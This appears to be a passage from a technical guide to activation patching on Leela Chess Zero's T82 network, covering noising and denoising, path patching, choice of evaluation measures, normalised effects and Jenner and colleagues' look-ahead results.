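$$N_{\ell,S} + D_{\ell,\bar{S}} = v(\text{clean}) - v(\text{corr})$$

This equation gives another check on the code and makes the meaning of necessity precise. If noising d5 has no effect, then denoising the other 63 squares restores the whole difference, so d5 is unnecessary because the other squares are sufficient. The equation doesn't hold for heads, because swapping a head's output leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

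In the clean run, the vector on d5 after layer 10 depends on clean vectors on many squares in earlier layers. If denoising with this vector restores the evaluation, the vector contains sufficient information at that depth, but the network may have computed that information elsewhere.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer produces "Prize" from the two words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore it, because "Peace" is still missing.

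In language-model experiments, the clean input is usually the one on which the model gives the right answer. The label is more arbitrary when the pair tests a concept such as material. Either the position with the b2 pawn or the one without it could be the clean one, and exchanging the labels turns noising into denoising. It also exchanges the two rules, since

$$1 - \max(a,b) = \min(1-a,\, 1-b)$$

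Either stored copy of the threat is enough for it to affect the network's evaluation, so both must be absent to remove that effect. A claim that a square is necessary should therefore specify what it is necessary for. The terminology also varies. Some papers call noising "resample ablation" and denoising "causal tracing", while *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* calls them indirect and direct interventions.

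### Running both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda's advice is to understand how the directions differ and to use whichever suits the case. More recent work makes the comparison between them part of the method. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, note that most methods for finding circuits use only noising. They classify connections between components by running both directions:

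- A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, like the minimum.
- A connection that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, which needs any one of them, like the maximum.
- A connection that both find belongs to what they call an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs, like the average.

They tested the classification on GPT-2 small, a language model of about T82's size, by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. OR gates mostly received connections from components with the same function, which fits the idea that these connections are backups.

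The combined method found more of the components that mattered. Removing its circuits hurt GPT-2's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. However, the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's output by themselves. A circuit needs only one of several backups to work, so noising alone may be enough to find a working explanation, but it isn't enough to find every place where the network stores a threat.

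A year later, *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) used the same classification in a study of how further training changes language models.

Chen and colleagues found the labels reliable only when noising and denoising selected about the same number of connections. If noising selects many more, some additive connections look like parts of AND gates. A researcher comparing noising and denoising maps of the board should therefore mark about the same number of squares as important in each.

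Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once from the network's gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes. With noising, it misses OR gates completely, because a tiny change to one copy makes no difference while the other is intact. Full patching of T82 takes little enough compute that the shortcut is unnecessary.

Jenner and colleagues, and later Sandmann and colleagues, used only noising when they patched T82's squares and measured the move output. Jenner and colleagues also used only noising for the value output. Their maps may therefore understate the importance of squares that hold a copy of information stored elsewhere. Denoising the same pairs would show by how much.

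### What the size of an effect includes

A large effect on the edited square in T82's first few layers only reflects the difference in the input, and Jenner and colleagues call it unsurprising. The layer at which this effect declines and the other places it appears are more informative.

The two directions can also give different results here. If noising b2 no longer has an effect after layer 6, the information may have left b2, or another square may also hold a copy. If denoising b2 after layer 6 still restores the evaluation, b2 still holds a usable copy.

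A patch measures the total downstream effect, which is everything the swap changes in later layers. It doesn't undo what the square sent to other squares in earlier layers. The effects of patches at different depths also overlap. If information about a missing pawn stays on b2 from layer 0 to layer 9 and the evaluation depends on it throughout, patching b2 at each of those ten layers will show about the same effect, and adding the results would count the same information ten times. Effects on different squares may not add up to the total either. In the toy case, the two noising effects add up to 0 with the maximum and 2 with the minimum, although the whole difference is 1.

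Smolgen computes T82's attention biases from all 64 squares, so swapping the activations on one square can change all 98,304 biases in a layer. The lczerolens component list also shows that smolgen normalises 6,144 numbers together, 256 for each head, so a change in one head's numbers rescales those of the others.

A small edit may still change the biases only modestly. Monroe and colleagues found that the bias in their networks adapts mainly to global features, such as the stage of the game, and less to the location of individual pieces. A researcher can test this for a given pair by repeating a patch with all later biases held at their clean values. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that depends on bias changes.

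Normalisation acts on each square's vector separately, so it doesn't move information between squares. But swapping one head's output also rescales the rest of the vector, which may account for part of the head's patching effect. This rescaling can also make the effect of swapping two heads together differ from the sum of their separate effects, even when they are in the same layer.

### Following a single path

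Path patching narrows the total effect to one route by letting a swap affect only one chosen later component. Suppose that patching head A in layer 5 changes the evaluation, and so does patching head B in layer 12. A may act through B, or it may affect the value head directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. To measure the route through B:

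1. Run the clean position with A's output swapped, but hold all other attention and feed-forward outputs before B at their clean values.
2. Record the output that B computes from this altered input.
3. Run the clean position again with only B's output replaced by the recorded one, and let everything after B run freely.

Any change in $v$ comes from A's direct effect on B. Holding every attention and feed-forward output after A at its clean value instead measures A's direct effect on the value head.

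The board-game precedent used Leela Zero, a convolutional Go network with 40 layers and 256 channels, each holding one number per point of the board. The experiments concerned ladders, sequences in which each attacking move forces a reply until the chased stones reach the edge and die. A defending stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, lets them escape. In 50 pairs of boards that differed only in such a stone, the network gave the move that continues the ladder an average log probability of −0.925 without the breaker and −3.375 with it, equivalent to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. All the patching effects are fractions of this gap, so they measure changes in the move output.

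Path patching showed that layers before layer 10 had almost no direct effect on the move, though later layers depended heavily on the first five. Most of that influence ran through one channel, channel 118. Swapping it in layers 0 to 4, which replaces only 1,805 numbers, produced 79.9% of the gap, compared with 15.7% for the next most important channel.

The channel doesn't detect ladders, however. Moving one stone so that no ladder remained barely changed the channel's activations but completely changed the move probabilities. The channel seems to mark a stone that would matter if there were a ladder, and other parts of the network determine whether there is one. A patch on a chess network could mislead in the same way, since a head might respond to the open g-file whether or not Black has any pieces left to attack along it.

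Leela Zero's layers apply a nonlinear function, ReLU, to the whole residual stream. The solution was to rewrite each layer as its input plus a remainder,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + f(x)) = x + \tilde{f}(x)$$

which is exact by the definition of $\tilde{f}$ and makes the paths additive. The same algebra is possible in T82, but there the remainder would mix what a layer adds with the rescaling of everything already in the vector. The procedure with heads A and B avoids this by holding the components' outputs fixed and letting the normalisations run. Sandmann and colleagues made a similar choice when they read moves from T82's intermediate layers: they set the later layers' outputs to zero but kept the normalisations.

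T82 has 60,480 pairs of heads in different layers, so testing every head-to-head path would take at least that many patched runs per position pair. Restricting the search to the ten heads with the largest individual effects leaves at most 45 paths. If the ranking comes from noising alone, those ten may not include heads that matter only as backups.

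## Measuring a change in the evaluation

Every patched run outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Comparing patches requires reducing these to a single number, written $v$ in the formulas for noising and denoising. Two reasonable definitions of $v$ can differ on which of two patches had the larger effect, or even on the direction of a change.

### The measures

Let $W$, $D$ and $L$ be the win, draw and loss probabilities, which sum to one, and let $\ell_W$, $\ell_D$ and $\ell_L$ be the corresponding logits. The simplest measure is $W$, but it does not distinguish draws from losses.

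Win log odds put the same information on a scale without limits:

$$\ln\frac{W}{1-W} = \ell_W - \ln\left(e^{\ell_D} + e^{\ell_L}\right)$$

Jenner and colleagues used this measure in their experiments on T82's value head. A value of zero means a 50% chance of winning, which is a clear advantage in chess. Lc0 (2023) puts the draw probability from the starting position at about 58% for its strong networks of that time. If the players split the other 42% equally, each would have win log odds of about −1.3. Loss log odds, $\ln\frac{L}{1-L}$, measure the risk of losing in the same way.

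Expected score counts a draw as half a win:

$$E = W + \tfrac{1}{2}D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + W - L)$$

The second form shows that win minus loss, $W - L$, is the same measure on a scale from −1 to 1. Leela's tree search uses a single number for each position, and $W - L$ is the simplest way to get one, according to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*.

Before July 2019, Leela's networks output only an expected score, which doesn't show how likely a draw is. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) illustrates this with two drawn games from the Top Chess Engine Championship, both consistent with an expected score of 0.5. In one, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22 onwards, but Leela gave both sides solid winning chances and put the probability of a draw below 50% until move 50. In the other, Leela predicted a draw from early on.

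A single raw logit is hard to interpret. Adding the same constant to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a patch could raise $\ell_W$ by 2 without affecting the evaluation. Differences between logits avoid this problem:

$$\ell_W - \ell_L = \ln\frac{W}{L}, \qquad \ell_W - \ell_D = \ln\frac{W}{D}$$

Together, these two differences determine the whole output. Heimersheim and Nanda favour logit differences in language models partly because they are almost linear in the residual stream, so each component adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference. That argument is weaker for T82 because its value head puts a small nonlinear network between the square vectors and the logits.

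A divergence compares the complete outputs. With $P$ for the clean probabilities and $Q$ for the patched ones, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

where $k$ runs over win, draw and loss. It registers any change but gives no direction. It also becomes infinite if the computer rounds one of the patched probabilities to zero, which happened to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, with a small language model. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Jenner and colleagues used to choose their pairs, is always finite.

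### Two patches with the same expected score

Suppose the clean output is 0.60/0.30/0.10 for win, draw and loss. Patch A changes it to 0.45/0.50/0.05 and patch B to 0.55/0.30/0.15. Both patches lower the expected score from 0.75 to 0.70. The table gives each change as patched minus clean, so a fall is negative.

| Measure | Patch A | Patch B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | −0.15 | −0.05 | By how much did the chance of winning change? |
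| Win log odds | −0.61 | −0.20 | How much did the odds of winning change, even close to 0 or 1? |
| Loss log odds | −0.75 | +0.46 | How much did the odds of losing change? |
| Expected score | −0.05 | −0.05 | How many points per game did the side to move gain or lose? |
| Win minus loss | −0.10 | −0.10 | The same, on a scale twice as long |
| $\ell_W - \ell_D$ | −0.80 | −0.09 | Did the balance between wins and draws change? |
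| $\ell_W - \ell_L$ | +0.41 | −0.49 | Who is favoured if the game is not drawn? |
| KL divergence from clean | 0.089 | 0.012 | How much did the whole forecast change? |

Patch A lowers both players' winning chances and makes a draw more likely. Patch B moves five percentage points from the mover's win probability to its loss probability. The patches have equally large effects on expected score, but A's effect on the win log odds is three times as large as B's. They shift the difference between the win and loss logits in opposite directions.

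All of these answers are valid. Expected score is a natural choice for a missing pawn because it measures how much the pawn affects results. An attack on the king may raise both players' winning chances, since the attacker often takes risks. Expected score can then stay the same while the probabilities of a win, draw and loss change a lot.

### Whose chances, and which sign

T82's value head gives the probabilities for the side to move. Taking the other player's point of view swaps $W$ and $L$, so the expected score becomes $1 - E$ and win minus loss changes sign. Win log odds change by more than their sign. In the example, they are 0.41 for the mover on the clean position and −2.20 for the opponent. Converting every position to White's point of view therefore mixes the mover's win log odds, when White is to move, with the mover's loss log odds, when Black is. Keeping the side to move's point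 of view avoids this.

The sign of the change also depends on the edit. In the invented position from earlier, removing White's b2 pawn lowers White's prospects and removing Black's b7 pawn raises them. Suppose a head carries the material balance, and patching it changes the expected score by −0.04 in the first pair and +0.04 in the second. The signed average is zero, but the average of the absolute values is 0.04.

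A signed average shows whether a patch consistently favours one side. An absolute average shows the typical size of its effect, but it can't fall below zero, so a head whose effects vary randomly around zero still gets a positive score. It helps to count each effect as positive if it moves the evaluation towards that of the corrupted position and negative if it moves it away. The material head then averages +0.04, and the head with random effects averages about zero.

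Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can appear to succeed just by damaging the network. Damage makes the output less certain, so it can lower a high win probability much as a missing pawn would. Pairs in which the edit raises an already high win probability help distinguish damage from a real transfer, because a patch that transfers the difference should raise the probability further, while damage will probably lower it.

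### Saturation

A small change $\delta$ in win log odds changes the win probability by about $W(1-W)\,\delta$, which shrinks towards zero as $W$ approaches 0 or 1. A patch that lowers win log odds by 1 reduces the win probability by 23 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only 1.7 points if it starts at 99% and 0.6 points if it starts at 1%. A map of patching effects in probabilities would therefore look almost blank in won and lost positions, even if the log odds changed as much as in a balanced one.

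Log odds have the opposite fault of exaggerating changes in nearly decided positions. A fall in win probability from 99.9% to 99% lowers them by 2.31, slightly more than a fall from 50% to 10%, which lowers them by 2.20. If the lost wins all become draws, the expected score falls by 0.0045 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. A few nearly won positions can therefore dominate an average change in log odds, even though their expected scores have barely changed.

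Win log odds also stay the same when probability moves between draws and losses. If a patch changes the win/draw/loss probabilities from 0.02/0.88/0.10 to 0.02/0.48/0.50, the expected score drops from 0.46 to 0.26, but the win log odds don't change. This matters when measuring the effect of material, because in a balanced endgame neither side has much chance of winning, so losing a pawn may mostly turn draws into losses.

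Some saturation occurs in the network itself. According to the Lc0 project, a player who is one pawn down can usually hold the position and one who is two down usually loses, but going from 10 pawns down to 11 makes no difference. The value head learns to predict results, so training does little to make the network distinguish a 10-pawn deficit from an 11-pawn one. If the output doesn't contain that difference, no formula applied to it can recover it. Studies of material therefore need clean positions whose result is still uncertain.

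### An early comparison on language models

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of measure affects a result. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and made corrupted prompts by replacing the subject with another, such as a different landmark. They copied feed-forward outputs from the clean run into the corrupted run, five neighbouring layers at a time. For each measure, they summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided this by the sum for the middle subject tokens.

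The effect at the end of the name was 4.33 times the effect at the middle when the researchers measured it by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when they used the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the two measures differed on which place mattered more. The equivalent in chess would be two measures differing on whether the evaluation depends more on the edited square or on the king's square.

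A second experiment showed that measuring probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small had to choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence, and an earlier study had identified two heads that made it do worse. In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. One of the two heads had an effect of −2.2 points, too small to stand out from the other heads. Logit difference detected both. The same problem arises in a chess denoising experiment if the corrupted position has a win probability of 2%, because a head that lowers the evaluation can reduce it by at most 2 points.

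Later work has found cases where the choice of measure matters less. *Weight Patching* (2026) scored patches in a language model by the divergence of the output and by the similarity of an internal vector to a reference, and found nearly the same heads and neurons with both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since this takes little compute once the patched run is complete. Agreement between measures is stronger evidence than any one of them. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most.

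### The share of the gap

The normalised effect expresses a noising patch as a fraction of the difference between the two positions:

$$R = \frac{v(\text{patched}) - v(\text{clean})}{v(\text{corr}) - v(\text{clean})}$$

The formula gives 0 if the patch transfers nothing and 1 if it transfers the whole difference. Negative values mean the patch moves the output away from the corrupted one, and values above 1 mean it overshoots. For denoising, the clean and corrupted outputs swap places in the formula. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls this version "recovery" and calculates it for several measures side by side.

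Normalising puts all measures on the same scale, but they can still give different results. Suppose the corrupted output in the worked example is 0.40/0.40/0.20. Patch A then transfers 75% of the gap in win log odds and patch B transfers 25%, but each transfers 33% of the gap in expected score.

Plain divergence is misleading here. The corrupted output is 0.088 from the clean one, and patch A's output is 0.089 from it. A appears to reproduce the full effect of the edit, although the edit doubles the risk of losing and A halves it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) restores the direction by subtracting one divergence from another:

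$$m(Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P^{\text{corr}}\,\|\,Q) - \mathrm{KL}(P^{\text{clean}}\,\|\,Q)$$

This is high when the patched output $Q$ is close to the clean one and low when it is close to the corrupted one. Expanding the logarithms gives

$$m(Q) = \text{constant} + \sum_k \left(P_k^{\text{clean}} - P_k^{\text{corr}}\right)\ell_k$$

where $\ell_k$ are the patched logits. The directional divergence is therefore a weighted logit difference, with the largest weights on the outcomes that the edit changes most. That may explain why it gave results close to an ordinary logit difference in the language model. In the chess example, it credits patch A with 22% of the gap and patch B with 32%, the reverse of the ranking by win log odds.

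If the two positions have almost the same evaluation, the denominator of $R$ is close to zero. With expected scores of 0.750 and 0.749, a patch that lowers the score by 0.005 counts as transferring 500% of the difference. Two positions can also differ on one measure but not on another. The win/draw/loss outputs 0.60/0.30/0.10 and 0.52/0.46/0.02 have the same expected score, 0.75, but their win log odds differ by 0.33.

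Such values are common in practice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested whether a known set of attention heads could, on its own, reproduce GPT-2's preference for the right name, and measured how much of that preference it reproduced. On some prompts, the score was tens of thousands of percent.

Wu and colleagues traced extreme scores in similar experiments to the denominator. On one prompt, the error in the normalised score was 0.27 for a set of 31 connections and rose to around 80 as they added more, although a larger set should reproduce the model better. The worst scores tended to occur on prompts where the full model barely distinguished the two inputs. The error before normalisation tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the sets of connections hadn't failed there.

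*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) replaces a denominator of exactly zero with one but leaves near-zero denominators unchanged. It also divides by the absolute value of the gap. In chess, the sign of $R$ would then show whether the evaluation rose or fell, rather than whether it moved towards the corrupted position's evaluation. Papers should state which version they use.

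### Averages, maxima and percentiles

With thousands of pairs, a researcher also has to decide whether to normalise each result before averaging or to average first, and the two methods can give very different answers. Suppose one pair has a gap of 1.0 and a patching effect of 0.5, and another has a gap of 0.01 and an effect of 0.05. The separate ratios are 50% and 500%, which average 275%, but dividing the summed effects by the summed gaps gives 54%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, where averaging the percentages of individual prompts gave substantially higher scores than taking the percentage of the averages.

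Dividing sums is more stable because pairs with tiny gaps receive little weight. In chess, though, some edits help the mover and others hurt, so the gaps can cancel. Orienting every pair first prevents this. With $E_i$ for patched minus clean and $G_i$ for corrupted minus clean in pair $i$, the combined share is

$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(G_i)\,E_i}{\sum_i |G_i|}$$

Averaging over pairs gives the mean effect of patching a component. For squares, this average is useful only if the square plays the same role in every pair, as the edited square or the square of the mover's king does. An average for d5 over unrelated positions mixes positions where d5 holds a hanging knight with positions where it is empty.

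The maximum over squares is the size of the strongest effect on any square. To compare three squares with known roles against the other 61, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the 61 in each puzzle, then averaged these maxima. Here too, the order of the steps can change the result. If the only nonzero effects in two pairs are 1 at d5 in the first and 1 at g4 in the second, the average of the maxima is 1, but the maximum of the averages is 0.5.

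A maximum also picks up noise. If the effects on 61 squares were independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, the largest would still average about 2.3 standard deviations. This noise makes Jenner and colleagues' comparison strict for the squares with known roles, but it would exaggerate the evidence for a claim that some square always matters.

Percentiles show how the effects are spread across pairs. A mean of 0.5 could come from an effect of 0.5 in every pair, or from an effect of 5 in a tenth of them and no effect in the rest. An even spread suggests a component that the network uses all the time, while a few large effects suggest a specialised one, perhaps for a particular kind of attack. For some experiments, Jenner and colleagues sorted the puzzles by effect size and plotted the whole distribution.

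The error bars come from the binomial distribution, because each puzzle's effect has an independent 90% chance of falling below the true 90th percentile. With 22,500 puzzles, the 95% interval for that percentile runs from about the 20,162nd smallest effect to the 20,338th. With 100 pairs, it runs from the 84th to the 95th, so a small study gives little information about rare, large effects.

### Why the best move's log odds measure something else

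Most published patching experiments on T82 measure the log odds of the best move. Win log odds use the same formula, and Jenner and colleagues label both kinds of result "log odds reduction", so readers have to check which output a graph shows.

The policy head is trained to match how the search divided its effort among the moves, so a move's probability depends on which other moves are available. If an edit gives White a second winning move, the probability of the first might drop from 80% to 30%. Its log odds would fall by 2.2, although White is still winning. Conversely, a player's only legal move has probability 1, even if it allows checkmate.

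The opposite mismatch is likely in the material pair, where losing the b2 pawn lowers White's expected score but probably leaves the best move unchanged. A patch that carries the information that the pawn is missing would then change the evaluation but not the move output. A researcher who measured only the move would conclude that the patched component does nothing.

### What to report

The most useful data to publish are the three logits from each run (clean, corrupted and patched) for every pair, because readers can calculate all the measures of the evaluation from them. Lc0's displayed output can't replace the logits, because the engine rounds probabilities to thousandths and, since version 0.30, can rescale them to reflect the players' strength.

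A summary of the results needs at least the following:

- The mean change in expected score, from the mover's point of view and oriented towards the corrupted position. It shows whether an effect matters for results.
- The mean changes in win log odds and loss log odds. They reveal effects in nearly decided positions, and together they show whether a patch makes the game more drawish or favours one player.
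- The normalised effect as a ratio of sums, with the average size of the gap. If the study leaves out pairs with small gaps, it should fix the cutoff before patching and say how many pairs it removed.
- The median, the 10th and 90th percentiles and the most extreme effects. Miller and colleagues urge researchers to check the worst case as well as the average, because a good average can come from large errors in opposite directions.
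- The change in the best move's log odds, in a separate column. It shows whether the patch affects the evaluation alone or the choice of move as well.

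## Which layers, squares and heads change the value output

The main patching results for Leela's value output come from an appendix to Jenner and colleagues' paper. They patched T82 using two measures, the log odds of the best move and the win log odds, and found effects on the same squares at similar depths. The clearest difference is attention head L14H3, which has a large effect on the evaluation but not an unusually large one on the move. The paper's first version, from June 2024, covered only the move output. Jenner and colleagues added the value results for the NeurIPS version later that year.

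### Squares that affect the best move

The experiment used about 22,500 puzzles, each with one pair of positions, and the copy of T82 that works without a history. For each pair, the researchers copied one square's vector after one layer from the corrupted run into the clean run (noising) and recorded how far the log odds of the best move fell.

In one puzzle, White's knight goes to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook mates on h4. The edit is on h6. Patching h6 has the strongest effect in an early layer, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 dominates in the late layers. Averaged over the whole set, the strongest effect also moves from the edited square to the target square of the 3rd move, then to the target square of the 1st.

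Patching the 3rd move's target square after layer 10 lowers the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The strongest effect from patching any other square averages 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. Because there are so many puzzles, two standard errors are only 0.04 for the first figure and 0.01 for the second.

The architecture explains the early and late parts of the sequence. At the start, the two runs differ only on the edited square, and at the end, the policy head computes a move's score from its starting and target squares. Nothing in the architecture requires h4 to matter in between. The rook will move there only after Black has replied.

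Jenner and colleagues could not fully explain why the second move's target square lacks a similar effect. The opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or making the network overlook Black's best reply may not make White's first move look any worse. They also don't know why the information is mainly on target squares, when the policy head uses starting squares as well.

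### Heads that affect the best move

The researchers then patched the output of one attention head at a time, on all squares at once. L12H12 had by far the largest average effect on the best move. Its location in layer 12 is consistent with the results of patching individual squares, where the 3rd move's target square is important around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target square dominates after layer 12.

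L12H12's attention weights suggest that it moves information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, and in 29.8% of the puzzles the largest is the one for this pair. In the example, g6 receives information from h4.

To test whether that connection matters, the researchers set only this weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights that T82 computes for each position. In over 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by more than 1.5, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

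This test is an ablation, so it doesn't depend on the choice of edit, but it removes everything the connection carries.

The moves preferred at intermediate layers support the same timing. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between players that each used the policy read from a different layer. The rating rose only from 993 to 1117 between layers 5 and 11, then reached 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The steep improvement begins at the layer where L12H12 is, though those layers contain many other components too.

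A different group of heads carries information in the other direction, from a future move to its consequences. Jenner and colleagues identified these heads by inspecting attention patterns and call them piece-movement heads. 22 connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. These 78 heads, out of 360 in T82, are spread fairly evenly over the layers.

If the 3rd move brings a rook to h4, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers set to zero the weights that carry information from the 3rd move's target square to other squares, but only in heads that match the moving piece. They kept the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still consider the move itself. They used only puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the 3rd move, because these have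 further consequences to work out.

The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. The same operation had little effect in heads for other types of piece, or when the researchers blocked information from a random square instead. Damage to attention weights alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Piece-movement heads probably also have many simpler uses, such as finding which pieces currently attack each other.

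### The same tests on the value output

For the appendix, the researchers repeated all four tests and measured win log odds in place of the best move's log odds.

| Test on T82 | Effect on the best move | Effect on the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one square after one layer | Passes from the edited square to the 3rd move's target, then to the 1st move's target | Same pattern |
| Patch one head | L12H12 stands out; the colour scale is labelled up to 0.4 | L14H3 stands out; the scale is labelled up to 1.00; L12H12 has an effect of 0.49 |
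| Set one L12H12 weight to zero | Falls by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles; the other 4,095 weights matter much less | Similar result; the graph's axis runs to 10, against 8 for the move |
| Block piece-movement heads at the 3rd move's target | Falls by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles; the controls have little effect | Similar result; both axes run to 8 |

The appendix presents the value results as graphs and gives only one effect as a number, the 0.49 for L12H12. The text describes this as the result of ablating the head, but the graph it refers to shows patching effects. The vertical axis of the graph for squares is labeled "correct move", carried over from the main experiment, although the caption specifies win log odds.

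An effect of 0.49 would lower a win probability of 50% to 38%. No exact value has been published for L14H3's effect, but if the colour scale ends near the largest value, as such scales usually do, the head lowers win log odds by about 1 on average. That would lower a win probability of 50% to about 27% and make L14H3's effect roughly twice as large as L12H12's.

Jenner and colleagues write that L12H12 is just as important for the value head as for the policy head and only looks fainter because L14H3 stretches the colour scale. The absolute reductions are similar, but they are changes in the odds of two different events, and the positions in each pair differ by different amounts on the two outputs. The selection rules guarantee a gap of at least 2.2 in the best move's log odds but set no minimum for the evaluation, so a reduction of 0.49 in win log odds might be most of the gap or a small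 part of it. Dividing each reduction by the gap for that output would show whether L12H12 matters equally to both.

### What the shared layers predict

Nearly all of T82's computation happens before the policy and value heads split. Based on the layer sizes Sandmann and colleagues give, the value head has about 287,000 weights, or 0.3% of the network's parameters, and the main part of the policy head has about 1.8 million. A patch in the body gives both heads the same altered set of 64 vectors, so Jenner and colleagues expected similar results for both.

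Some of the agreement follows from the method. In the early layers, most of the difference between the two positions' activations is still on the edited squares, so patching those squares should have a large effect on any output that differs.

In the middle layers, a change to the move output need not come with a change to the value output, because the network could store the information for each in different dimensions of the vectors. But the 3rd move's target square affects both outputs, which suggests that the network doesn't separate them completely. This makes sense in these puzzles, because only one move keeps the advantage. If the knight move to g6 leads to mate, it is the best move and White is winning. If it doesn't, usually neither is true.

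Patching L14H3 shows how the policy and value outputs can still respond differently. L14H3 is in the last attention layer, after which the network only transforms each square's vector separately and passes the result to the policy and value heads. The patch therefore reaches the value head almost directly, whereas attention in layers 13 and 14 can move the information from L12H12 between squares again.

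L14H3 may write to squares that the best move neither starts from nor lands on. The value head uses those squares, but they can affect the best move's probability only through the scores of competing moves. L14H3 may also write to the best move's start and end squares, but in dimensions that the policy head does not use. Or it may shift the scores of all legal moves by a similar amount, which the softmax cancels.

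Patching L14H3's output one square at a time would help decide between these explanations. This takes 64 runs per pair of positions, and each run gives both outputs. If the effect on the evaluation comes from squares unrelated to the best move, the first explanation is right. If it comes from the move's own squares, a further test could check whether all the move scores shift together. Jenner and colleagues report that the head is important but don't investigate what information it carries, so no evidence yet links it to material, threats or the king.

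### Late effects on a single square

For the move output, late effects have to concentrate, because the best move's own score depends on only two of the final vectors.

The value head takes all 64 vectors as input, so the same concentration of the effect on one square is more informative about the evaluation. A swap on one square after layer 14 changes only 32 of the 2,048 numbers that enter the head's small network, or 1.6%. If the win log odds fall sharply, those 32 numbers must encode much of the difference between the two positions.

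The 1st move's target square also varies between puzzles. It may be g6 in one and b2 in the next, and the value head has separate, fixed weights for each square. To produce the average effect, the value head must be able to use this kind of information on many different squares. This is plausibly because the body already has to gather information about a strong move on its target square for the policy head, and the value head has learned to use it there.

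A small effect on a square is harder to interpret, because many small effects could together be large. Suppose that swapping any one of 61 squares lowers the win log odds by 0.05. The strongest single effect is then only 0.05, and the line for "other squares" would lie close to zero. But if the effects add up, swapping all 61 together lowers the win log odds by 3.05.

The published graphs therefore can't rule out an evaluation that is spread over the board. Noising every square except the edited square and the two target squares at once would test for this. Denoising those three squares together would also test for it, because after any given layer the two effects must add up to the full gap. If restoring the three squares recovers nearly the whole evaluation, little of the difference is spread over the rest.

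### Information about the decisive line

The pattern in T82 follows the winning sequence of moves. In the example, the vector on h4 contains information about what happens when the rook arrives there, and replacing it with the corrupted vector worsens the network's forecast for White. A chess player could describe the lost information as a mating threat, as danger to Black's king, or as the fact that the knight sacrifice works, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these descriptions.

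The choice of pairs adds to the difficulty, because the filters remove most edits that affect an evaluation for obvious reasons. Some of the remaining edits add or remove a pawn, but they also spoil the winning move, which usually matters far more than a pawn. The measured effect combines the two.

The results also depend on how squares are grouped. Jenner and colleagues averaged over squares with the same role in the winning line. A head or square that tracks king safety might show up more clearly in an average over the squares around the king, regardless of the moves in the solution. That average could be computed from the same patched runs, which cover all 64 squares in every puzzle. In mating puzzles the two groups would overlap, since the decisive moves often land close to the king.

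The tests also don't show how the network obtained the information on h4. It might work through the knight move, the capture and the rook move in order, or it might recognise a familiar mating pattern. Patching h4 would lower the evaluation in either case, because the pattern also depends on whether the rook can use that square. The ablation of piece-movement heads suggests some general mechanism, because the relevant heads change with the piece that makes the 3rd move. However, Cruz found that the network's look-ahead depends strongly on the position.

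### Puzzles whose solution is overridden

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether the same information is present when the network ends up choosing the wrong move. They repeated the patching on the released T82, using puzzles in which the right move ranks first at a middle layer but later drops from first place. Of these 8,648 puzzles, 7,460 gave a valid position pair, and 5,597 remained after they excluded those in which the edited square and the target squares overlap.

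The right move already has a low probability in these puzzles, so requiring it to fall below 10% would mean little. They relaxed this selection rule and required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1 instead. They also grouped the 3rd move's target with the targets of all later moves in the line and took the largest effect in the group, so their curve isn't exactly comparable with the original one.

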